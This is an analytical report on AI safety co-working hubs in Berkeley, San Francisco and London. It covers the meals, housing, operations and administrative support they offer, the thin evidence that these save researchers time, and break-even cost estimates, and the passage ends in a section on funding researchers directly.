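# How AI safety hubs take practical work off researchers: meals, housing, operations and administration

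## What AI safety hubs are and why they take over practical work

An AI safety hub is a shared workplace for people from several organisations that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The hub's own staff run the building. Members, who have standing access, include independent researchers living on grants, employees of small non-profits, and people from universities, governments and AI companies. The main hubs are in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. They offer desks, meeting rooms and usually cooked meals, and some also help members get visas, find housing or receive grants.

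Suppose a funder has promised three researchers a grant to study how language models deceive people. Somebody must find them a room, buy monitors, arrange lunch and get a visa for one of them. The funder will pay a charity but not private individuals, so they must also either found a charity or find one willing to take the money on their behalf. The funder wants to pay for their core work, which is the research, writing or policy work that a member has funding to do, rather than for these tasks. Practical overhead is the time that members spend on food, housing, equipment, premises, visas, payroll and similar tasks instead of core work. It is measured in hours, not money, so it excludes the rent but includes the week somebody spends looking for the room. A researcher working alone has no payroll to run, but also no colleague to share the errands.

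Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the founders of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), complained that promising researchers must get past many distractions before they reach their research. Their example was the legal structure that a new group needs before it can accept a grant. Their remedy was fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing legal body receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own.

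### The argument from saved time

The reasoning behind the design has four steps:

1. Hours of AI safety research are scarce, and funders value them highly.
2. Practical tasks use up some of those hours.
3. Specialist staff can do the same tasks more cheaply.
4. One such staff can serve many small groups.

If all four steps hold, a funder gets more research by paying for a hub than by giving the researchers the same money and leaving them to handle the practical work themselves. Each step rests on a premise that one might doubt.

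Funders clearly pay a good deal for research time. In 2026, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley for people moving into the field, offered each fellow a stipend of $8,400 a month and a research budget of about $15,000 a month. Scarcity is harder to establish. Fox and colleagues themselves report that many strong graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, struggle to find posts because existing organisations offer so few, so the field is not short of people willing to work. The premise therefore has to be limited to researchers whom funders already trust and pay. Their time is scarce, and funders cannot easily get more like it by hiring.

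There is some first-hand evidence that practical tasks use up research hours. In *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, an operations specialist with twelve years in other kinds of non-profits describes a common pattern: researchers start a research organisation, and in the first year the founder ends up doing the operations, badly, "at the expense of the research only they can do". (Operations, or ops, means the staff and tasks that keep an organisation running, from premises and purchasing to finance and compliance.) The specialist admits to being new to AI safety and asks for correction. Members of LISA report relief from the problem in its *Testimonials Member Organisations*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says that LISA's staff free up time by organising food and getting office equipment. Will Saunter of BlueDot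 Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that LISA has significantly lightened BlueDot's logistical workload. This is the most direct evidence there is, but it is weak, because nobody gives a number of hours and four of the five people who wrote testimonials sat on LISA's advisory board.

An hour of errands may displace something other than an hour of research, though this argument assumes it doesn't. A researcher who orders monitors at nine in the evening loses an hour of leisure, and one who can think hard for only five hours a day will still manage only five if someone else does the shopping.

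A good office manager costs about as much per hour as a junior researcher. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute that runs a hub in Berkeley, advertised in *Co-working Space Manager* (2025) for someone to run the space day to day so that "researchers can focus on their work", at $90,000 to $125,000 a year. Twelve months of the Astra stipend come to $100,800, which is inside that range. The saving therefore has to come from something other than lower wages. Perhaps the manager does in twenty minutes what takes a newcomer a morning. Or perhaps the researcher's hour is worth much more to the funder than the researcher's wage, in which case handing over a task makes sense even if the manager is no quicker at it; economists call this comparative advantage. Either way, the handover must be quick, because a member who has to explain an errand at length might as well run it.

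The claim that one staff can serve many groups is the best supported of the four. Two hundred people can together employ a cook, an IT technician and a security officer, which a group of three cannot do. *Director of Site Services*, a 2026 job notice from Constellation, describes a team of about eleven, mostly kitchen staff, looking after a building that more than 200 people use each week. Mox, a hub in San Francisco, reported a team of five for 183 members. The counts are not comparable, since someone who comes once a week needs less from the staff than someone who eats two meals a day there, but both teams are far beyond what a small group could arrange for itself. Sharing staff depends on the groups wanting much the same things. They plainly do for lunch and the internet connection, but less so for visas and accounts, where each case has its own rules.

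A shared staff does not always need a shared building. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, handles accounting, grants, expenses and personnel matters for AI safety projects, but does not advertise desk space. The argument for sharing staff therefore supports a common back office for paperwork, which can be anywhere, and only food, equipment and premises require a shared location.

People in Berkeley's effective altruism community often spent money to save time, even outside the office. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources; much of the early money and staff for AI safety came from it.) ES and Vaidehi, two members of the community, described this habit in a guide for newcomers in the summer of 2022. They wrote that people there valued their time very highly and would, for instance, take an Uber where they could walk, and they warned visitors that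 the visible wealth might shock them. The shared offices were well stocked, provided all meals and had nap rooms. ES and Vaidehi attributed the local culture partly to the influence of Silicon Valley. They also mentioned that some people worked long hours and came in at weekends, so the nap rooms may also have helped keep people in the building. The guide is good evidence that people spent money this way, but it does not cover whether the time saved was worth the money.

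### The benefit of company

People who defend hubs often combine this argument with another, that researchers learn from each other by sharing a room. Constellation makes the second argument when recruiting for its Founders Residency, a six-month programme for people starting AI safety organisations. It says Silicon Valley grew because engineers, founders and investors worked close together, so people, money and ideas moved easily between firms. Working close together also gave them tacit knowledge, the things people know from experience but rarely write down. Constellation says AI safety has its own such cluster in Berkeley. Fox and colleagues give everyday examples of what an ordinary office lacks, such as somebody who can help set up a software package or who will spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a new idea.

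Saving researchers time and giving them company are separate benefits, and an organisation can provide one without the other. Ashgro saves its clients time but gives them no company. The Founders Residency does nearly the reverse, since it supplies desks, meals and introductions, but Constellation tells applicants that it provides neither fiscal sponsorship nor back-office support. A hub meant to save time should be judged by whether its members put in more hours of core work, and it hardly matters who sits at the next desk. Who sits there matters more than nearly anything else if the aim is company, and such a hub might succeed even if its members spent fewer hours working alone.

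The LISA testimonials mention both the practical support and the people, but they are more specific about the people and include no comparable stories about time saved. Hobbhahn puts the talented people in the building "first and foremost" and mentions the food and equipment afterwards. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, a small research company, credits the managed office with reducing the company's operational burden, but tells a story about meeting its first full-time research hire there. Saunter recalls finding extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the UK government.

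A cooked lunch spares members the shopping and seats them together, but these two benefits can conflict, because a discussion over lunch can easily take longer than a trip to the sandwich shop. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, says on Constellation's website that every lunch there sparks rich discussions. Austin, who started Mox, listed as one reason against starting it that coworking might be bad for focus, and recalled that the investor Paul Graham had refused to offer coworking to the start-ups in the Y Combinator programme.

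### The main hubs

Most figures for the size of hubs come from the hubs' own recruitment notices and fundraising appeals, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

The team that ran LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021. That autumn the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explained that a healthy website no longer seemed enough, and that the team would look for what else was holding back people who wanted to improve the long-term future. It advertised for a generalist to join a new campus team and invited anyone who wanted to build "a 1000-person strong campus" to get in touch. In a comment on the announcement, a reader objected that many qualified people could not leave a city, a partner and a house for the Bay Area. A team member replied that success in five to ten years might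 look like a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and growing hubs of 50 to 200 in other cities. The Bay Area came first because it already had enough organisations to fill an office.

The offices never approached that size. According to ES and Vaidehi, about 140 people had access in the summer of 2022, and about 40 worked there in any given week. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came to parties. Lightcone closed the offices on 24 March 2023, mainly because its leaders had lost confidence in the wider community the offices served.

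By the summer of 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical AI safety research, was already running **Constellation**, a hub in downtown Berkeley. Redwood's team of about 30 shared the space with staff from other organisations, including Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is a main funder of hubs and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Constellation catered more for organisations than for people working alone. It is now a project of an independent non-profit, the Constellation Institute. Nicole Ross was listed as the institute's interim chief executive in Constellation's staff list of October 2026. In November 2026 the hub occupied seven floors and housed more than 25 organisations. It hosts 200 people a week, fewer than half of the 500 that Lightcone's team once imagined.

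FAR.AI had its main office in the Lightcone Offices. In March 2023, the month those offices closed, it opened its own hub, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure has since claimed that its office heavily influenced both FAR Labs and Constellation. FAR Labs had about 30 members after six months, most of them from four organisations, and more than 40 people by 2025. In November 2026, FAR.AI was still inviting applications from visitors and long-term members on its *Programs* page.

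**LISA**, the London hub, opened in September 2023, partly for researchers who couldn't work in the Bay Area because of visas or family. It soon housed Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, along with cohorts from MATS and from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. It has since become a registered charity, and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a general support grant to it. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, one of whom joined in March 2026. In May 2026, LISA was advertising talks and hackathons at the centre.

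After closing its offices, Lightcone Infrastructure focused on Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that it opened for bookings in 2023. Lighthaven is a hub only in a loose sense, because customers book it for conferences and residencies lasting days or months rather than for permanent desks, and outside organisations run almost all of the events. Lightcone called 2025 the busiest year so far, but warned in December that it would start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million for the year ahead.

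**Mox.** Austin, who works at the charitable funding platform Manifund, wondered why all the hubs were in Berkeley when so much important work on AI was happening across the bay in San Francisco. The leaders of Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs all liked the idea of a hub there and hoped somebody else would build it. Mox launched on 15 February 2025, according to its managers in *An incubator & community space in SF*. A year later it occupied four floors with 15 private offices, and between 50 and 80 people came in on a typical day. Its membership is broader than that of the Berkeley hubs and includes animal welfare groups and some technology start-ups. In March 2026 Mox reached its main fundraising target, and it expected to cover its running costs from its own revenue by the end of the year.

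## What the hub does: meals, housing, office operations and administration

### Meals

A researcher who works alone has to arrange lunch, and dinner too if the work runs late. Constellation employs its own cooks to make these meals for its members. Its job notice for one of the cooks described a team that plans each week's meals together and cooks for everyone from vegans to meat-eaters in a rented kitchen down the street from the office. At the time, the building hosted more than 150 people a day. According to Constellation's *Kitchen Delivery Lead*, a driver labels the lunches and dinners, loads them into a van and takes them to the office and to other offices that Constellation works with. The driver also helps with the grocery shopping and washing-up, and porters clear the dishes.

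Constellation says it has about eight kitchen staff. If all of them are full time, they work about 320 hours a week, or roughly 25 minutes per person per day for a building of 150 people. This is a rough estimate, because the staff and occupancy figures come from notices written at different times. Many people spend no more than 25 minutes a day making a sandwich for lunch and reheating leftovers for dinner. So the kitchen probably doesn't reduce total work by much. It moves the work from researchers to cooks, which makes sense only if an hour of research is worth a good deal more than an hour of cooking.

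LISA buys its meals from local suppliers and serves lunch at 12.30 and dinner at 6 on weekdays. It recommends this to training programmes as a way to avoid "the headache of managing daily food orders". On a training programme, the organiser orders for the whole group, so the catering saves the organiser more time than it saves the participants. FAR.AI also offers a catered lunch and dinner every day at FAR Labs. Mox, which sums up its priorities as "Community over amenities", only subsidises meals through Forkable, an online ordering service, so somebody still has to place an order.

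LISA's members tell it that the meals are one of the main attractions, but the service leaves gaps. Constellation and LISA both stop serving on Friday evening, although some people in Berkeley work through the weekend. A member who is busy with a problem at half past twelve must stop working or miss lunch. Dinner at the office is little help to a parent who has to cook for a family anyway, and a member who comes in twice a week still has to shop for the other days.

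### Housing

People look for a room far less often than they look for lunch, but each search takes longer. ES and Vaidehi advised visitors to Berkeley in 2022 to start looking more than three weeks ahead. Most people in the community lived in shared houses or flats of three to nine people and advertised spare rooms in Facebook groups, and high rents led many young people to share a bedroom. In early August one of the best-known houses was full for several weeks and asked people to stop enquiring. This is a lot of effort for somebody who is staying only three months.

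According to *Visiting Fellow*, a listing with a deadline in October 2025, Constellation gave visiting fellows housing in Berkeley for three to six months, repaid their travel costs and fed them on weekdays. Fellows still had to make arrangements for the home they left behind, which might mean finding a subtenant or persuading a partner to come along. Constellation seems to treat its Astra fellows differently, though they stay for five months. The 2026 listing for that programme mentions a stipend, a workspace and help with visas, but no housing. The listing's text is an AI-generated summary, so it may leave something out. The stipend of $8,400 a month will cover rent, but fellows apparently have to spend time finding a room themselves.

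The London hub's help with housing is less clear. When Fox and colleagues launched LISA, they listed "accommodation" support among its services for residents but did not say whether this meant rooms, introductions to landlords or just advice. LISA's *Membership overview* covers desks, private offices and events but not housing.

When Lightcone told members in early 2023 that it was closing its offices, it added that the first of its two "Lighthouses" had already shut and that the second would stay open for a few more months, until the lease ended. Lightcone did not explain what the Lighthouses were, because members already knew. They may have been shared houses for members, but this is a guess based on the name and the separate leases. If it is right, the closure shows a risk of the arrangement, since members who get both a desk and a bedroom from one organisation can lose both when its plans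 change.

Hubs have mainly helped people on short stays with housing. A researcher who moves to Berkeley or London permanently should expect to find a home without a hub's help.

### Office operations

A new group that wants its own office has to find a space, sign a lease, order desks and find out who to call when the heating fails. At Constellation, a director of site services oversees four people who each run one area: site operations, IT, security and safety, and the kitchen. Constellation expected the whole team to grow from 11 people to between 16 and 19 within two years.

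Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, a job notice from when the hub had five floors, best describes the daily work. The lead hires contractors, deals with the building's managers, buys furniture and equipment, and oversees the construction of new rooms. When something breaks, a researcher sends a request and the lead gets it fixed. The lead also checks how fully members use the desks and meeting rooms. Other staff look after computer security, food safety and compliance with workplace rules, which a group of three might not know about until something went wrong.

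LISA gives each participant in a visiting programme a workstation with a 32-inch monitor, and FAR.AI's *Programs* lists adjustable desks, each with a wired internet connection. Mox rents out offices by the month with thirty days' notice, so a new group doesn't have to guess how many people it will employ in two years.

Hubs still leave researchers some chores. LISA's cheaper desks go to whoever arrives first, so their users must find a seat each morning. At Constellation, visiting fellows can use the building all night, but the site operations lead works from 8.30 to 5 on weekdays and comes in at other times only for urgent problems, so somebody whose monitor breaks at ten in the evening will probably have to wait.

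Practice helps with buying things, which supports the claim that a specialist can do such jobs faster than a newcomer. In *How I buy things when Lightcone wants them fast*, a Lightcone staff member recalls getting ten sofas in two days when the website quoted five days to three weeks, and 1,000 square feet of hardwood flooring in three days when the salesperson had first said two weeks. The buyer's early attempts were desperate scrambles, but experience produced a list of tricks, such as asking whether the supplier could divert an order already on its way to a more patient customer.

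Some of the work that a hub's staff do exists only because the hub does, so it shouldn't be counted as work taken off researchers. For example, three researchers in a rented room would never need 1,000 square feet of hardwood flooring. Part of Constellation's security work also falls into this category, because a building that receives hundreds of visitors a year needs more careful access control than a room whose three occupants know each other.

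Running a hub also takes time from people who could be doing other work for the field. Ben Pace, who helped to run the Lightcone Offices, thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week there, and ideally half, to notice what was going wrong and how the culture was changing. The team was developing a second site at the time, and Pace found it lost a lot of focus by going back and forth. The net time a hub saves the field is the time it saves its members minus the time spent running it.

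### Administration

A new project that isn't a legal entity often needs a fiscal sponsor to hold its grant. Convergence Analysis, a US charity that sponsors a handful of outside teams, explains in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* that it also provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns, and checks that the money goes to a charitable purpose. The project's leaders still have to win the grant and choose whom to hire, and they now have to satisfy the sponsor as well as the funder.

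An employer of record does a narrower job. It legally employs someone and runs their payroll while they work for another group. This can matter a great deal to a foreign researcher who needs an employer to sponsor their visa.

Fox and colleagues offered LISA's residents immigration and operational support from the start, and listed fiscal sponsorship and employer of record as "upcoming". There is no sign that LISA ever delivered those last two services. According to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, LISA became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, more than a year after the office opened. Until then it was poorly placed to hold charitable money for others. LISA mentioned neither service when it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, calling the co-working space its "primary project", or in its descriptions of what members and visiting programmes receive.

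There is almost as little evidence of immigration help. LISA wanted its chief executive candidates to have the right to work in Britain already, saying only that sponsorship might be possible for the right person. If it could not promise a visa to its own chief executive, it was probably not arranging many for its members. It may well have written letters or given advice informally, which would not appear in a list of benefits.

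Constellation gives foreign Astra fellows visa support and guidance, but founders in its residency have to find fiscal sponsorship elsewhere. Visa advice cannot shorten government processing times, and ES and Vaidehi warned that visitors who did not qualify for the American visa waiver might wait several months for a visa. They also warned that foreigners may not work in the United States without a visa that permits it.

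Hubs probably have good reasons to provide lunch more readily than payroll. A cook can easily make one more portion, but every new employee needs a separate contract and perhaps a visa application. Administrative mistakes are also more serious. If lunch is bad, members eat elsewhere that day, but a sponsor that mishandles a grant can get into legal trouble and leave a project unable to pay its staff. Staff can also process invoices from anywhere, so a hub has little advantage over specialists such as Ashgro or Convergence.

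GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers founders much of what LISA had planned. It gives people starting new projects in the field a salaried post for twelve months, about $150,000 in seed funding through partner funders, and fiscal sponsorship. Founders who take the post don't have to set up a payroll before they can pay themselves. GovAI presumably already had staff to handle contracts and salaries, whereas LISA would have had to build such a team alongside its office.

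### Evidence of time saved

LISA collected and published nine statements from people who used its office, five from member organisations and training programmes and four from visitors and other researchers. Three of the statements, from Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, mention having less practical work to do, but none of the nine includes an estimate of the hours saved. Eight praise the community or the contacts people made there.

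Henry Sleight, writing on behalf of a MATS cohort, came closest to making a claim about output. Sleight told LISA that the scholars "commented on their increased productivity" in the office, and that the cohort would not have been possible without it. This account is second-hand and does not separate the effect of the desks and meals from the effect of being around other researchers. Callum McDougall, writing for ARENA, mentioned only the talks, the discussions and the jobs participants later got, although ARENA's organisers would have had to find rooms and desks for a whole class without LISA.

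The visitors do not mention logistics either. Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR.AI, told LISA about asking a paper's author questions directly while following up on the paper. The omission of logistics is unsurprising, since visitors have an employer and an office elsewhere and a short visit relieves them of very little practical work.

The largest figure anyone has given for a hub's effect comes from a MATS participant who spent a summer in the Lightcone Offices. Replying to the news of the closure, the participant wrote that they had learned about AI alignment more than three times as fast there as before. This is an estimate of learning speed, not hours worked, and the participant credited conversations with other alignment researchers, whom they had lacked before. They were also on a mentoring programme at the time, which would have sped up their learning wherever they worked.

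Reports on training programmes can't easily fill the gap. According to Fox's summary, the impact report on ARENA's fifth course assessed the course partly by whether it attracted strong participants and taught them useful skills. Many things besides the office affect those results. High marks for the food or housing would show that participants were content, but not how they spent the time they saved.

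University figures on administrative work would not carry over well to hubs. When professors complain about administration, they often mean grant reports, ethics approval and committees, which a hub's cooks and technicians can't help with. Academics also already have a finance office and a payroll, which a new AI safety group lacks. A survey of professors could therefore overstate the burden in some respects and understate it in others.

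Lightcone counted the keycards that people used each week. Constellation planned to judge its site services by whether systems stayed up, how quickly staff dealt with incidents, whether users were satisfied and whether the teams kept to their budgets. These measures are useful for running a building, but they don't show whether members do more research than they would have done at home. To find out, a hub could ask new members to keep a diary of their working hours for a few weeks before they join and again a few months later. Even that would be imperfect, because people often join a hub just as they start a new grant or job, and their hours would change anyway.

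Whether freed time turns into research probably depends on how much of it comes at once. Catering frees perhaps twenty minutes at midday, which is too short for most people to get far with a hard problem. Finding a room for a visiting fellow saves the fellow whole days, but mostly before the fellowship begins, when the fellow may still be working elsewhere or on holiday. Fiscal sponsorship might free several weeks of a founder's time just when the founder has a grant and wants to start. LISA seems never to have delivered fiscal sponsorship, but it could have saved more research time per person than the meals.

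How much a researcher gains from this help also depends on whether they did the chores before. Hobbhahn and Rumbelow, who wrote two of the three statements about lighter practical work, both sat on LISA's advisory board, which Fox and colleagues describe as made up of the leaders of member organisations. The leader of a small organisation often handles jobs such as ordering monitors, so both had good reason to notice when LISA's staff took them over. A junior researcher at Apollo or Leap Labs may never have done these jobs, and would have gained little besides lunch.

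Larger employers have staff who handle practical work for everyone, including the leaders. Staff of Open Philanthropy worked at Constellation in 2022, and people affiliated with Anthropic and several universities have worked at LISA. Their employers already had people to run payroll, buy laptops and arrange visas. When these researchers move to a hub, its operations team takes over work that another team was already doing, so their week hardly changes. A hub will therefore save the most research time if it gives its desks to independent researchers and the founders of very small groups. Staff of established institutions may still be worth hosting, but mainly because others benefit from having them around.

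## What it costs, who pays, and how many hours it must save

When Lightcone closed its offices in Berkeley, it published their running costs. It paid $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors, and guessed that its staff's time cost another $75,000 a year. Twelve months of rent, food and contractors come to $1.32 million, so the offices cost about $1.395 million a year. A reader who replied to the announcement calculated $2.22 million by treating the $75,000 as a monthly cost, and others in the discussion kept using the wrong figure.

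The guess for staff time may be too low. It is less than the bottom of the salary range that FAR.AI later advertised for a single office manager, and Ben Pace alone wanted to spend a good part of each week in the building. Lightcone also reported spending $2.25 million in one year on the offices and the Lighthouses together, without saying how much went on each. (The Lighthouses turn out to have been houses where visitors could book a room for up to three weeks, not permanent shared homes.)

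The rent, though, was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, by Lightcone's own estimate. The team started in a WeWork, a commercial shared office, because it didn't yet know whether anyone wanted the space. There it could open in three weeks, without negotiating a one- or two-year lease. It then spent about a year deciding where to move, and often wanted to be able to leave at two months' notice. At two-thirds of the rent, the offices would have cost about $1.115 million a year, so the flexibility cost about $280,000 a year. That seems a fair price for a short trial, but less so for one that lasted a year and a half.

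### The break-even formula

A hub pays for itself when the research time it frees is worth more than the extra money it costs. For one member over one year, the condition is:

*hours saved per week × working weeks × value of an hour > hub's cost per member − what a desk and food would have cost anyway*

The break-even hours are the hours per week at which the two sides are equal.

If the Lightcone Offices had 100 members who each worked 46 weeks a year, each member cost $13,950 a year, or about $303 per working week. If an hour of core work is worth $100, each member had to gain about 3.0 hours a week to cover that cost, before any subtraction. The required gain is 6.1 hours if an hour is worth $50, and 1.5 hours if it is worth $200. Of these assumptions, only the number of members has a source, Oliver Habryka's later recollection that 100 or more people had more or less permanent access.

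Current funding gives some idea of which value is right. Constellation's Astra fellows receive a stipend of $8,400 a month, which is about $55 an hour if they work 46 weeks of 40 hours a year. Adding the research budget of $15,000 a month brings it to about $153. A funder that pays these sums presumably thinks the work is worth at least as much, so $50 looks low for researchers like these. But $153 may be too high for an extra hour, because the research budget doesn't grow when the fellow works longer.

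The hours each member must save depend as much on the number of members as on the value of an hour. By ES and Vaidehi's count, only about 40 people used the offices in a given week. At $100 an hour, the office had to free about 303 hours of core work a week to justify its cost, or 7.6 hours for each of those 40 people, nearly a full working day. Lightcone thought that guests made the true number of visitors 30 to 50 per cent higher than its keycard records showed, but somebody who drops in for an afternoon is unlikely to be spared several hours of errands.

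Subtracting what a researcher would have spent without the hub can change the answer even more. Lightcone told its members that after the closure they could rent their rooms directly from WeWork for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks. For a researcher who would otherwise have rented the cheapest room alone, at $12,000 a year, the hub cost only $1,950 more, and saving 25 minutes a week would have covered it. A researcher who would otherwise have worked at the kitchen table would have saved nothing on the desk. If the hub's meals replaced $150 a month of this person's groceries, which is another assumption, the break-even falls only from 3.0 hours a week to 2.6. Even that saving goes to the researcher and not to the funder, unless the funder pays smaller stipends to people who eat at a hub.

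LISA's costs are similar. In an early fundraising appeal, LISA put the basic cost of an office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year, which covered staff wages and minimal office functions. That is about $10,200 per place. On the same assumptions, each member would have to gain 2.2 hours a week to cover the cost if every place were taken, or 3.3 hours if only 80 were.

LISA also offered funders a budget of $2.28 million, which added subsidised space for individual researchers and new organisations. It is unclear from the appeal whether members still had to pay part of the rent under the basic budget. If they did, the full cost per place was nearer $19,000 and the break-even about 4.1 hours. A third budget, of $3.74 million, included ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each. These are research grants that a funder could pay wherever the fellows worked, so they don't belong in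 the cost of the hub.

| Case | Cost per person per year | Hours a week at $50 | At $100 | At $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices, 100 members | $13,950 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Lightcone Offices, 100 members, rent cut by a third | $11,150 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Lightcone Offices, 40 people in a typical week | $34,875 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| LISA, basic budget, all 120 places filled | $10,167 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
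| LISA, basic budget, 80 places filled | $15,250 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| LISA, $2.28 million budget, all 120 places filled | $19,000 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

All the hours in the table are before the subtraction and assume 46 working weeks. No hub has measured the hours it saves, but a catered lunch that frees twenty minutes a day would free about 1.7 hours in a five-day week. Lunch alone might therefore save enough hours for a member who would otherwise have paid for a desk, but almost certainly not for one who comes in twice a week and has a free desk at home.

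The same arithmetic works for a single service, such as fiscal sponsorship. Fiscal sponsors usually take between 6 and 12 per cent of a project's income, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. A project with an income of $200,000 a year would pay $12,000 to $24,000, which at $100 an hour equals 120 to 240 hours of the founder's time, or three to six 40-hour weeks. Founding a charity instead could easily take that long in the first year, and it brings legal and accounting bills. In later years sponsorship saves less time, but the sponsor still charges its fee. Lightcone Infrastructure began sponsoring a few projects in 2025 and mostly charges them nothing.

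### Who pays

Members paid nothing to work at the Lightcone Offices. Grants covered the cost, and someone on Lightcone's team thought Open Philanthropy would have kept paying the same price if the offices had stayed open.

FAR Labs charges its members dues, though FAR.AI, which runs it, did not publish the amount. About six months after opening the hub, FAR.AI said that dues covered the daily cost of the office, while grants would pay for programmes, workshops and outside visitors. The office was running at cost or at a slight loss, and FAR.AI wanted members to support it fully. One advantage of dues is that an organisation that gets little from the office can stop paying for it, whereas a free hub has to guess how much its members value their desks.

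LISA is funded by both fees and grants. On an undated price list, it charges £450 a month for a hot desk, £648 for a dedicated space and £340 for lunch and dinner on weekdays, all including VAT. It may offer a lower price to researchers who couldn't otherwise afford to work there. If the £648 is for one desk, as seems likely, filling all 120 desks at that price would bring in about £778,000 a year excluding VAT. That is roughly four-fifths of the basic budget, so LISA would probably still need some grant money.

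It has received much more than it needed to fill that gap. Open Philanthropy first gave £640,000 over two years for the co-working space, then added £563,600 for general support. In March 2025 the funder recommended another £1,268,000, about $1.65 million at the time, which alone would cover the basic budget for about sixteen months.

Constellation's finances are harder to read because it also runs fellowships and other programmes. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* (2023) records a $3 million grant for the Berkeley office, which people from roughly 20 organisations were using. Some of the foundation's own staff worked there. It later gave $3.2 million for general support. Two further grants, which Open Philanthropy puts at $16.75 million in total, were for research, workshops, residencies, fellowships and related operating expenses. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this went on desks and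 meals.

Constellation spent $2.81 million in 2023 and had 13 employees, according to *Constellation Research Center*, its profile on Cause IQ, a website that compiles charities' tax filings. The hub earned $1.06 million from its services, presumably mostly fees from the organisations based there, which would cover about 38 per cent of its spending. It also reported $4.90 million in contributions, but $4.34 million of this was money and other assets that Redwood Research transferred when Constellation became a separate body.

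The $2.81 million in the filing probably covers only part of a year's work, so dividing it by the number of people in the building would understate the annual cost per person. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, another summary of the filings, shows that the two best-paid employees received about $104,000 and $91,000 in 2023, and about $250,000 and $275,000 in 2024. Unless both got large raises, they started partway through 2023. The hub's revenue rose to $12.6 million in 2024. Lucido Data lists the hub's expenses for that year as zero, which must be a gap in the data.

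Hubs that rely on desk fees have trouble staying full. *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 study of whether a similar venue could work in Washington, found that non-profit co-working spaces in this community tend not to support themselves. It names Mox and, with less confidence, Constellation among those that depend on grants or donors. It attributes the problem to members leaving when they join a larger organisation or when their project fails or outgrows the space. Mox may become an exception if it meets its target of covering its running costs.

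### Lighthaven

Lighthaven earns most of its money from events. When it opened for bookings, it charged roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, with large discounts for projects its owners thought valuable. Customers who pay the full price have decided that the venue is worth it, so nobody has to estimate the hours it saves them. A discounted or free booking is weaker evidence of the venue's worth. Lightcone Infrastructure now prefers to charge wherever it can, partly because of how free desks affected social life at its old offices.

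To create the campus, Lightcone Infrastructure bought a run-down hotel and spent about $7 million to $8 million renovating it, more than it had expected, because the buildings had extensive water damage and mould. It lost about another $1.5 million on operations in the first years. A philanthropist holds the $20 million mortgage at 5 per cent interest, or $1 million a year. Habryka has estimated that an ordinary hotel buyer might pay only about $15 million for the property, because they would throw away most of the improvements. He thinks the project made sense in hindsight, but that nobody would have funded it without the appetite for risk that came with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

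The venue has since come close to covering its costs. In 2025 it spent $3.6 million, including the interest, and took in $3.2 million. Lightcone Infrastructure covered the remaining $400,000 or so with donations, and also had to pay $1 million of interest deferred from 2024. *Lighthaven DC* gives a more favourable estimate, with an operating profit of about $850,000 from events and hotel stays, $150,000 less than the interest. Part of the difference may be that the study leaves out other costs of the campus. The study forecasts that revenue of $3.5 million in 2026 will cover the interest in full, but notes that bookings for the autumn were sparse.

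A venue that nearly breaks even can still close if its owner runs out of money for other projects. Lightcone Infrastructure, the parent organisation, needed about $2 million in donations for 2026, mostly for LessWrong and its other projects. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, about $57,000 more than the $1.4 million below which it had said it would start selling the campus. Donations made by other routes may not appear in that total. Lightcone says that Coefficient Giving no longer recommends grants to it, for reasons unrelated to its cost-effectiveness, and that it depends on private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports work on existential risk.

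### Complaints about lavish spending

Critics could object to hubs' free dinners or to rent at one and a half times the necessary rate, but the published complaints are less specific. Omega, an anonymous account that publishes critiques of AI safety organisations, passed on a comment from a member of Constellation who found the spending culture "a little over the top". The member's example was a set of unused servers that ran up bills of more than $10,000 while nobody hurried to switch them off. This is one anonymous person's impression, and a researcher working from home could leave servers running just as easily.

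By Lightcone's own figures, food and drink cost about $350 per member per month if there were 100 members. LISA charges £340 (about $430) for a month of lunches and dinners, so Lightcone's catering does not look extravagant if it served that many people. If only 40 people came in each week, the same bill was $875 a head, which does look extravagant. A hub can pay a reasonable price for each meal and still waste money by catering for people who don't turn up.

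Rent costs more than food and is harder to cut quickly. It made up 60 per cent of the bill for the Lightcone Offices. A hub would save more by renting in a cheaper district than by cancelling dinner, though its members might then lose time travelling.

### Giving the money to researchers instead

A more serious objection is that the same money could pay for more research directly. In the discussion of Lightcone's closure, a critic assumed that 30 people worked in the offices full time and that each would be a third less productive elsewhere, which would mean the offices added the equivalent of ten full-time researchers. The critic claimed that the same budget would cover salaries, lodging and office space for 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be doing this work, and offered to start with five of them for $20,000 a month.

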